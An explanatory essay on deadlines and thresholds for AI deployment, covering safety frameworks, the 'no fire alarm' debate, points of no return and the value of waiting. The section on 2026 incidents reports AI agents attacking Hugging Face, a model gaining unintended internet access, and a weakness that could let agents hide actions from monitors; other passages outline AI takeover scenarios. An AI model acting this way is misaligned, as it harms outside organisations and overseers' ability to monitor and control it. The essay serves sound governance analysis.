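# Deadlines and Cutoff Points for AI Deployment, and Why Harm May Give No Visible Warning

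## What deadlines, thresholds and triggers are

A cutoff is a point, set in advance, at which a decision or duty should change. Governments and companies use cutoffs to settle when an AI system may go into use, when somebody must review it, and when its makers must hold it back. For example, legal duties begin on 2 December 2027 for AI systems in uses that the EU's AI Act counts as high-risk, such as sorting job applications. Legislators had chosen an earlier date and postponed it, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets itself a danger threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. One way to reach it is for that automation to double the normal pace of AI progress.

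A deadline or a threshold can pass without any visible event. Software that ranks job applicants can work the same way the day after a deadline as it did the day before, and no single day in a laboratory looks different because the yearly rate of progress has doubled.

### The terms, and how they come apart

The European date is a deadline, a cutoff that depends on the calendar. Anthropic also set itself a deadline in February 2026, giving itself until 1 January 2027 to build an in-house method for finding holes in its safeguards that worked at least as well as its bug bounty participants combined. It finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

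Anthropic's danger line is a threshold, a cutoff that depends on something that has to be measured or judged, such as what a model can do, rather than on a date alone. The company defines a doubled pace as two years of baseline progress in one year. If, for example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in a baseline year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means roughly an 81-fold gain within twelve months. To find the baseline, the company looks at the fastest extended progress it has observed without much help from AI, and also at the progress it would expect without that help. The expected figure can't be measured directly because it estimates something that did not happen.

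A trigger is an observable event that sets off a prescribed action. For example, Anthropic must arrange an outside review of its risk report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help govern the company, requests one. The trustees can do this at any time, whether or not a model has come near a threshold.

A model can also cross a threshold without setting off any trigger. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined the systems Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the researchers concerned, at METR and at Anthropic, lean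 towards thinking the models had not. No duty began on 15 July, because under Anthropic's policy the threshold counts as met only when the company determines that it is. Anthropic disclosed such a determination in November, based on what it expects from future models.

The default is what happens at a cutoff if nobody acts or nobody can prove anything. Some deadlines have practically no default. Anthropic's first policy allowed three months between rounds of testing, and in 2024 the company finished a round three days late, but no pause followed. Anthropic disclosed the lapse that October, judged the added risk minimal, argued that the extra days had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months.

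### Stop unless safe, or go unless dangerous

If a cutoff has a default, it can be either to stop a system unless its makers show that it is safe, or to let it through unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

Anthropic's older policies mostly set rules for stopping. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. An earlier text of the policy, since replaced, allowed a model's release only if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were already in place. Amazon's wording, as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), leans the other way, promising safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a critical threshold.

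For many models, the wording makes no difference. Under either rule, a model that tests clearly below the line can be released, and one that tests clearly above it needs safeguards. The wording matters when the results are too close to call. Anthropic's older wording would hold such a model back until the safeguards were ready, because nobody can show that it is "far enough" from the line. Amazon's wording, read literally, would allow its release without safeguards, because nobody has shown that it crossed the line.

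One such model was Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic announced a risk report on it in February 2026, the company concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. The less reliably tests can distinguish between models near a threshold, the more the decision depends on the default.

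### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its developers pre-train it on large amounts of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They also run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. METR found that company policies typically schedule these during training, before deployment and after it. Deployment means putting the system into use. It often starts inside the company, and public release may come later or not at all. When METR investigated Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, staff were already working with unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

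Cutoffs can sit anywhere along this path:

| Stage | Example of a cutoff |
|---|---|
| Before training | Anthropic moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, to meet a higher standard of safety and security first |
| During development | OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at its "Critical" level, whatever the plans for release |
| Before internal use | Anthropic has a review process ahead of internal deployment |
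| Before public release | OpenAI's framework bars release of a model at its "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| After deployment | Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months |

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, describes the postponed training run, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the internal review. A cutoff that applies only at public release doesn't cover the work a model does for its developer before then. Anthropic's current policy covers part of that period. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it may keep using the model in the meantime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would go further. As Mathur describes the plan,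 companies would assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most thresholds for frontier models come from safety frameworks, which are policies that developers publish to set out which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

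*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that such a policy should take an if-then form. If a measurable sign of danger reaches a certain level, the protections must reach a matching level, and a developer that cannot get them there must pause. The second version of OpenAI's policy, as METR excerpted it in December 2025, comes fairly close to this structure. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". To set them, its staff trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identify the smallest set of abilities a model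 would need to follow them.

Thresholds can measure things other than capabilities, and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, compares the alternatives. A compute threshold measures the computing power used in training. It is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms can give a smaller model abilities that once required a larger one. A risk threshold caps the probability of a harm of a given size, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but nobody has the accident record needed to make such estimates reliable for AI. An outcome threshold is crossed if the model would uniquely enable someone to bring about a specified intolerable result. Capability thresholds are a compromise because they are easier to test than risk thresholds and more closely tied to harm than compute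 thresholds. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison use them.

Public pressure to set thresholds came from the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which unmitigated risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risks below them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations made a weaker promise, to work on shared thresholds.

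The companies' promise also had a deadline. They were to give details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025. IBM, Samsung and Mistral AI are listed as signatories in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* but were not on METR's list. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for missing the deadline.

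Legislators have since given frameworks some legal weight. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to these documents. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and describe its thresholds. It risks a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation remains unclear. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, which is one way to comply with the AI Act, must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

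The frameworks may not bind companies very firmly. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Still, no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, and many companies kept discretion over whether to pause.

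### Three ways a cutoff fails

People may be unable to tell when a system has reached a cutoff. The Frontier Model Forum's list of open questions includes how to determine whether a system has crossed one.

Harm may appear only after the decision that a cutoff was meant to govern. In its share prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warns investors that new capabilities may be discovered only once a model is in use, and may lead to safety incidents then.

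Or those bound by the cutoff may move it, as Anthropic did when it stretched three months between tests to six.

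## The argument that no alarm will sound

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody should count on some event to settle whether AI has reached a threshold. A company may hope for such an event when it cannot tell whether its own model has reached one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do. Yudkowsky was answering researchers who thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe and proposed starting once AGI looked closer.

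His argument has four steps:

1. People act on a danger when they know that others see it too, and tend to hold back when they don't.
2. A fire alarm gets people out of a building mainly by giving them this shared knowledge. As evidence of a fire it is rather weak.
3. Nothing short of AGI itself will do the same job for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every earlier sign.
4. So anyone who waits for an agreed sign will start too late.

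### The smoke-filled room

The claim that people look to each other before they act draws on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. While students filled in a questionnaire, the researchers piped smoke into the room through a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat in groups of three in which nobody knew about the smoke beforehand, and others sat with two actors told to look unconcerned.

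| Who was in the room | How often a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students, none in on the experiment | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student with two passive actors | 10% |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone (75%), whatever the others did, the chance of all three ignoring it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. Roughly 98% of the groups should therefore have reported it. Only three of the eight groups (38%) did. In the other five, nobody reported it even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. With only eight groups, 38% is a rough figure, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide.

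Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person hides their own worry, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that all is well. He thinks people then misread their own hesitation, believing they are unsure about the fire when they are worried about looking foolish. He says that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and that he can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a fire. If weak evidence held people back, they would hesitate even more at an alarm than at smoke. He thinks they leave because an alarm creates what philosophers and economists call common knowledge. Everyone has heard it and everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

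Later research supports the effect of company, but not in all emergencies. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, a virtual reality study, notes that researchers have confirmed many times that people in larger groups help less, and cites a review of 105 studies. But according to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a pooled analysis of earlier studies found that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where company can make people more likely to step in. In security camera footage from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents of public violence.

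One possible explanation for these findings is that people are most inhibited by the presence of others when they can't tell whether something is an emergency. That would be enough to support Yudkowsky's argument, since he expects the signs of AGI to be ambiguous. It would also mean that people could act quickly after an unmistakable incident.

### Why every sign is open to dispute

Yudkowsky's case against an agreed sign starts with the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to an invention can be this wrong, outsiders will do worse, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows and most people know much less. Experts also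 tend to judge how far off an advance is by how hard their work feels. It always feels hard because they are paid to work on the hard parts, and next year's tools may make the same work easy.

These examples are selective, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that many people who said "fifty years" were right. He argues that the confident forecasts sounded the same whether they turned out right or wrong.

Milestones don't give much warning either. Some people had expected that beating the world chess champion would require real progress towards general intelligence. After the computer Deep Blue did it in 1997, observers mostly concluded that chess required less intelligence than they had supposed. Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening, because the impressive tasks AI masters first will be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. He took AlphaGo's later success at the board game Go more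 seriously because its methods were more general. But he couldn't show that it meant AGI was ten years away, and he thought nobody else could.

He also doubted that the forecasts had much basis. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, one group estimated a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation within 121 years. Another group, asked nearly the same question, estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions, because the first group had already considered a series of particular jobs, but it is still large for a small change in wording.

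Rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up is an example of a process that gives no warning before it ends. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 after fifty misses and just before the final roll. A player who plans to get ready once the expected wait falls to five rolls will never get ready. Yudkowsky did not claim that AI progress is this patternless, and he allowed that the signs might become blatant very near the end. But he expected that, until then, people would stay about as uncertain as they already were.

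The last step, that waiting means starting too late, depends on how long preparation takes and on whether the point of no return comes before the harm is visible. Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers who put off safety work until they understood AI better would keep putting it off. He had noticed in his institute's early years that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later.

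### What real fire alarms do

Katja Grace, a researcher who has run large surveys of AI experts, doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. A participant who was alone jumped up to investigate, but one who was with actors stayed in the room. Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, told her that the participants were real but that the researchers never wrote up the results, so this is closer to an anecdote than a finding. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited until a fire warden told them what to do, then moved quickly. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant. One expert said that diners who could see the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish their meals.

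Such cases pose a particular difficulty for the idea of common knowledge, because once people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, they can no longer assume from the sound that everyone will think it reasonable to leave.

Grace suspects that alarms save lives in more ordinary ways. They wake people up, or alert people in another part of the building who haven't seen any smoke. They give a worried person something to point to other than their own nerves, and they make an unbearable noise. In schools and dormitories, an authority has also ruled that everyone must leave, so anyone who stays has to argue with the staff. Her evidence for this mix of explanations is mostly anecdote and introspection, but research on real fires fits the part about authority. Canter's *An Overview of Behaviour in Fires* found that people in house fires spent much of their effort looking for information and often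 behaved ambiguously. In hospitals, which have an organised and disciplined staff at all hours, nurses followed instructions and helped others to safety.

Grace is also unsure that embarrassment about fear is the main obstacle. Latané and Darley found in an earlier experiment that people were slower to help someone having a seizure if they believed others could hear it too, even though those others could not see how they responded. Fear of looking scared can't easily explain that. The students who ignored the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire, and suggested steam, air-conditioning vapour or even a truth gas, though they may not have known their own motives. Grace notices the same paralysis in herself when fear plays no part. She thinks she would find it just as hard to walk out of a silent room because hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. She guesses that people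 dislike standing out in general, and that leaving first feels like asking the others to follow, which they may refuse to do.

She also does not accept that groups need one decisive moment. She expects concern to build through conversation. For example, one person asks whether anyone can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA held a conference at Asilomar in the 1970s after concern had spread from a few of them, despite opposition from colleagues that lasted to the end. Several countries banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer after the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence was strong. The Academy presumably wrote that report because smaller groups were already worried.

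Grace's evidence counts most strongly against the claim that alarms work by creating shared knowledge. It also weakens the inference that people will act too late if there is no agreed sign, since they can respond to evidence as it mounts. If they could not, the lack of an alarm would be a reason to act on every danger anyone has imagined. Grace does not reject the prediction that there will be no agreed sign of AGI, and says she is agnostic about it. She also accepts a weaker version of the claim about behaviour, that people take fewer precautions on average when others are watching, and suspects that the collective response to AI will come too late.

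The most useful point in Grace's essay for anyone designing a cutoff is that people build fire alarms. Engineers decide how much smoke should set one off. A building's owners decide that everyone must leave when it rings, and they decide this long before any fire, when nobody is embarrassed to be cautious. Grace proposes doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks ahead of time, getting people with authority to agree on the precautions that must follow, and publishing how far away the benchmarks are. She also suggests that a company could give an employee the authority to halt projects, like a fire warden.

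Sounding an alarm is much harder when nobody has agreed on one. In *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a forum user urged leaders of effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, to declare that AGI might be near. The user later withdrew the post as rash, apologised to the forum and admitted that the post had no clear goals. Yudkowsky could say this shows someone being embarrassed for showing alarm. Grace could reply that the post, unlike a fire alarm, had no building rule behind it, so nobody knew what they were supposed to do.

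### Alarms and warning shots

For a cutoff, an alarm is a signal that people have agreed in advance how to interpret and respond to. It can sound even if no harm has occurred. A warning shot is a visible incident, smaller than the feared catastrophe, that shows the danger is real but doesn't settle how people should respond. After a small kitchen fire, for example, a household may buy an extinguisher, or it may repair the damage and carry on as before.

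Even a very large shock can leave people unsure what to do. Grace considers whether the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was an alarm for nuclear weapons. It was a natural moment for the whole world to take the danger seriously, but it is unclear what response would have been the equivalent of leaving a building when the fire alarm sounds. Three days later, the United States bombed Nagasaki.

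A warning shot becomes a trigger only if someone has written down in advance what must follow. Otherwise people have to work out the response afterwards, while still arguing about what the incident meant.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo might have been a warning shot, but he expected such warnings to change little because he believed that institutions that fail badly tend to keep failing. He argued that a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become careful when thieves publish a hundred million of them, because a country that could learn from that shock would probably have chosen better passwords already.

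### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, there were incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted outside their developers' control. The AI industry could learn from these warnings, but they are only a partial test of Yudkowsky's argument, because he was writing about signs that AGI is near.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. By then the attack had been over for a week and public for four days.

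OpenAI then began a broad review of what its models had been doing. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. The number of organisations informed doesn't show how serious the incidents were.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not intended it to have. The company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models.

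On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### What the incidents set off

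OpenAI's pause was the most direct response, but it lasted eleven days at most. The Press Trust of India dates the September incident to the 20th, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, the company tightened security, blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It says that the agents found previously unknown flaws and that it fixed them. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but the company itself decided when it had met that condition. The Straits Times reported the restart from a company statement dated 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

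Anthropic's postponement of its next training run until January was still in effect in early December. Nobody outside the company could hold it to the new date. An employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and a September essay by Dario Amodei also called for restraint. These could pressure companies but not bind them.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House unveiled an executive order the same day. Executive orders bind federal agencies and affect companies only through what those agencies do. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion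 to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord acquired its first dates on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets out what the White House announced:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for checking that its models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
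- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The promise to monitor unexpected access is a close match for what went wrong in July and September. But the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and the White House named no penalty for missing any of the dates. The earliest date is more than five months after the attack on Hugging Face. In early December none of the dates had arrived, so nobody could say whether the companies would meet them.

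One can read this record as showing that alarms did sound and people acted on them. OpenAI paused its most advanced training within days of an incident. A competitor postponed its next model. An administration that prefers not to regulate persuaded six rivals to accept outside auditors, then returned with deadlines. The incident clearly led to OpenAI's pause, but the timing doesn't prove that incidents caused the other responses. The sequence looks much like the gradual escalation that Grace described, and it counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that institutions would learn nothing from a shock.

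The other reading is that the incidents triggered no preset rule. OpenAI chose to pause training after the September incident, and it decided what to repair and when the repairs were sufficient. Had it kept training, the accord could not have stopped it, because the accord's duties were written after the incidents. Companies can also leave those duties unmet without breaking the law. California's SB 53 predates the incidents, but it holds developers to frameworks they write themselves.

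Both readings can be right because they concern different questions. The events of 2026 are good evidence that visible incidents can change what companies and governments do, but poor evidence that they would respond to a danger that had not caused an incident, or respond the same way next time. A pause that depends on a company's judgement after each incident may be longer when the public is watching and shorter when a competitor is about to release a model.

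These warning shots were also easy to notice. Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked it, and made the attack public before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. If a model gave bad advice to millions of people, or quietly weakened its developer's safeguards, there might be no victim able to report it. The weakness that METR and Redwood found, which could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, became known because reviewers looked for it.

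## Why the last time to act comes before the harm

A warning helps only if there is still time to act on it. A day's warning may be enough if a company can prevent the harm by switching off a model, but not if preventing it requires a new law, which takes months or years to pass.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied this idea to the fear that AI systems will take control of the world from people. He wrote for people who chose their careers partly by how soon they expected that to happen, and told them to plan around an earlier date, when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it by much. He called this the point of no return, a term that more generally means the time after which nobody can prevent an outcome, even if it has not yet happened. Kokotajlo thought this point for AI might come years before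 a superhuman AGI goes into use, so someone who spent those years training to help might finish too late.

He gave three examples of how it could already be too late while people still seemed to be in charge. In one, a developer has built but not released a superhuman AGI. Nobody knows how to align it, that is, how to make it pursue what people actually want. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The AI might need years to take over, but nobody has a way to stop it.

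In another scenario, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. The systems make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition.

In the last example, which needs hardly any advanced AI, systems that are good only at persuasion make public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risks seriously. A company that tested its models for general ability would find nothing alarming. Kokotajlo offered these examples as illustrations and did not estimate how likely they were.

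He also quoted Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, as saying people should "focus on the time of action" instead of the time of the event. Ord's example was climate change, where the effects come so late that the world could pass the point of no return before people feel them. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes both extinction and getting permanently stuck in a terrible political or economic system. By this definition, losing the ability to choose can itself be the catastrophe, though Ord expected that almost any realistic case would also be terrible for the people alive at the time.

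### Whether there is a single day

One reader objected in the replies that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do, so it isn't a fact about the world that they can discover. The reader's example was a ball dropped from rest, which speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second. If the only net available can hold a ball moving at up to 19.6 metres per second, it has to catch the ball within two seconds. If the net can hold a ball moving at up to 29.4 metres per second, the limit is three seconds. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to catch the ball without knowing how strong the net is.

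The reader also doubted that people would lose their influence over AI at any identifiable moment. They lose a little each time an opportunity passes. They lost some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some when OpenAI was founded. A future historian could date the day AI took power, but to date the point of no return, the historian would have to work out what would have happened if people had acted differently at every earlier stage.

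Kokotajlo's post had already allowed that control might slip away gradually, and that this might have started. He replied that he meant the influence a group still has today. Earlier losses don't count, and the point of no return comes when most of the remaining influence is gone. This definition avoids putting the date in the nineteenth century, but "most" is still vague.

The objection refutes the idea of one date that applies to everybody, but not the claim that influence can run out before the harm arrives. Kokotajlo's advice depends only on the second claim. The objection also suggests that someone who wants a date should first choose a countermeasure and then ask how late it would still work.

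### The timing rule

For any one countermeasure, the calculation is a subtraction:

last time to act = time of harm − lead time

The lead time is how long the countermeasure needs between the decision to take it and its taking effect. Suppose that a model will cause serious harm on 1 January 2030 unless somebody prevents it. With invented but plausible lead times, the last dates are far apart:

| Countermeasure | Lead time | Last time to decide |
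|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 1 day | 31 December 2029 |
| Build new safeguards | 6 months | 1 July 2029 |
| Pass and enforce a new law | 2 years | 1 January 2028 |

Suppose also that the first clear sign of danger appears on 1 March 2029. That leaves ten months to withdraw the model and four to start on safeguards, but the last date for a law was fourteen months earlier. If withdrawal would fully prevent the harm, missing the date for a law doesn't matter much. But if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, neither withdrawal nor safeguards on the developer's own servers will prevent it. If a law was the only way to prevent the harm, the point of no return was 1 January 2028, before there was any clear sign of danger.

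Acting on a signal can therefore succeed only if the signal comes before the last time to act. It has to come earlier still, because people need time to interpret it and agree on a response. If they argue for six months after the signal in March 2029, they also miss the July date for safeguards.

Voluntary measures inside one company can take effect much sooner than duties that several companies and a government have to agree on. The events of 2026 give a rough idea of the delays. OpenAI paused training within days of its September incident, while the first duties under the White House accord fall due more than five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

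The rule is harder to use when nobody knows the date of the harm. If the harm is as likely to come before 2030 as after it, someone who waits until the last date calculated for 2030 has a 50% chance of being too late. How much earlier to set the cutoff depends on how bad it would be to act too soon.

One of two ways to gain time without changing the date of the harm is to get the signal sooner. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that sceptics of an international agreement on advanced AI assume the danger will stay as abstract and controversial as it is now. If progress is gradual, he expects increasingly capable systems to make the threat visible. This is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's view that people will dispute every sign until the end, but it helps only if the threat becomes visible early enough.

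The other way is to shorten the lead time. Ord considers verification the main obstacle to an agreement, and the options he discusses include chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched cuts in computing power. Engineers could develop such chips, and governments could train inspectors, before there is a treaty. If a frightening incident then changed politicians' minds, they could act within months instead of waiting years for the equipment.

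### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people usually can't solve the timing problem by acting early, because they don't yet know what to do. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, control has become slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

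Control gets harder partly because people and institutions adjust to the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and then obstruct controls. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) describes other obstacles he identified. Competitors may all try to perfect the same design and stop looking for alternatives. Experts may defend the technology they work on. Large projects are hard to correct if they take long to build, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle.

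Experts, like machines, can entrench a threshold. In the 1930s a scientist named Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings set a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. When one person or a small group dominates the evidence, few others can notice that a threshold is wrong.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct. He recommended keeping several options open, building many small units instead of a few huge ones, and choosing projects with low fixed costs when nobody knows how expensive a mistake would be to fix. He also favoured technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and fix cheaply. However, large inflexible systems are often cheaper to run when nothing goes wrong.

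A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, though customers who rely on it will complain. Once a company publishes a model for download, it can't recall or fix the copies people have made, even if it discovers a danger a month later and knows exactly what to fix.

Some critics think the dilemma divides a technology's life too neatly into early and late. Genus and Stirling report that later researchers stress a middle period, when people from several disciplines can learn about a technology while it is still taking shape. People can also learn from similar technologies before the new one has a record. So the dilemma describes a tendency, and its severity depends on whether people learn about the technology faster than it becomes entrenched. A developer can influence both, for example by studying a model for longer before customers depend on it.

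### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why an irreversible decision can be worth postponing. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter published by the OECD, explains the idea with a forest that a planner could clear for farming. Once cleared, the forest can't be restored, but a planner who waits can still clear it later. Suppose that by next year scientists will know whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it does and only 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it next year is worth 140 either way. A planner who waits can therefore keep the forest if it contains the information and clear it if it doesn't.

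The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system. Suppose a company has a system with a 20% chance of being harmful. Deploying it now yields 10 if it is safe and -30 if it is harmful. Waiting reduces the gain from a safe system to 6, because people go without it in the meantime. If the wait shows that the system is harmful, the company never deploys it and gets 0.

| Choice | If safe (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
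|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −30 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Wait, and learn for certain which it is | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 6 | −30 | 4.8 − 6 = −1.2 |

If waiting settles the question, it is worth more than twice as much as deploying now (4.8 versus 2). The OECD chapter calls the difference of 2.8 the quasi-option value, the gain from being able to decide later with better information. If the company learns nothing by waiting, it has given up part of the benefit and still runs the whole risk.

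Most real tests fall somewhere between these extremes. Let q be the share of harmful cases that the wait reveals. The company still deploys the harmful systems that it failed to catch, so waiting is worth

4.8 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 30 = 6q − 1.2

Waiting is better than deploying now, which is worth 2, only when q is greater than 3.2 ÷ 6, or about 0.53. Waiting gives up 4 whenever the system is safe, an average loss of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the tests have to catch enough harmful systems to make up for that. (If q is below 0.2, the company would do better not to deploy at all after waiting, but that is worth 0, still less than 2.) The calculation assumes that tests never mistake a safe system for a harmful one. False alarms would raise the share of harmful systems that the company has to catch for waiting to be better.

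So in this example, a delay is worthwhile only if people learn something about the harm in question. Six months of careful tests could still have a low q if the harm takes two years to appear. A company can also use the time to build safeguards, which the example leaves out. If safeguards cut the loss from 30 to 3, waiting would be worth 4.8 − 0.6 = 4.2 even if nobody learned anything about the system. If nobody learns or builds anything during the delay, it only postpones the benefits.

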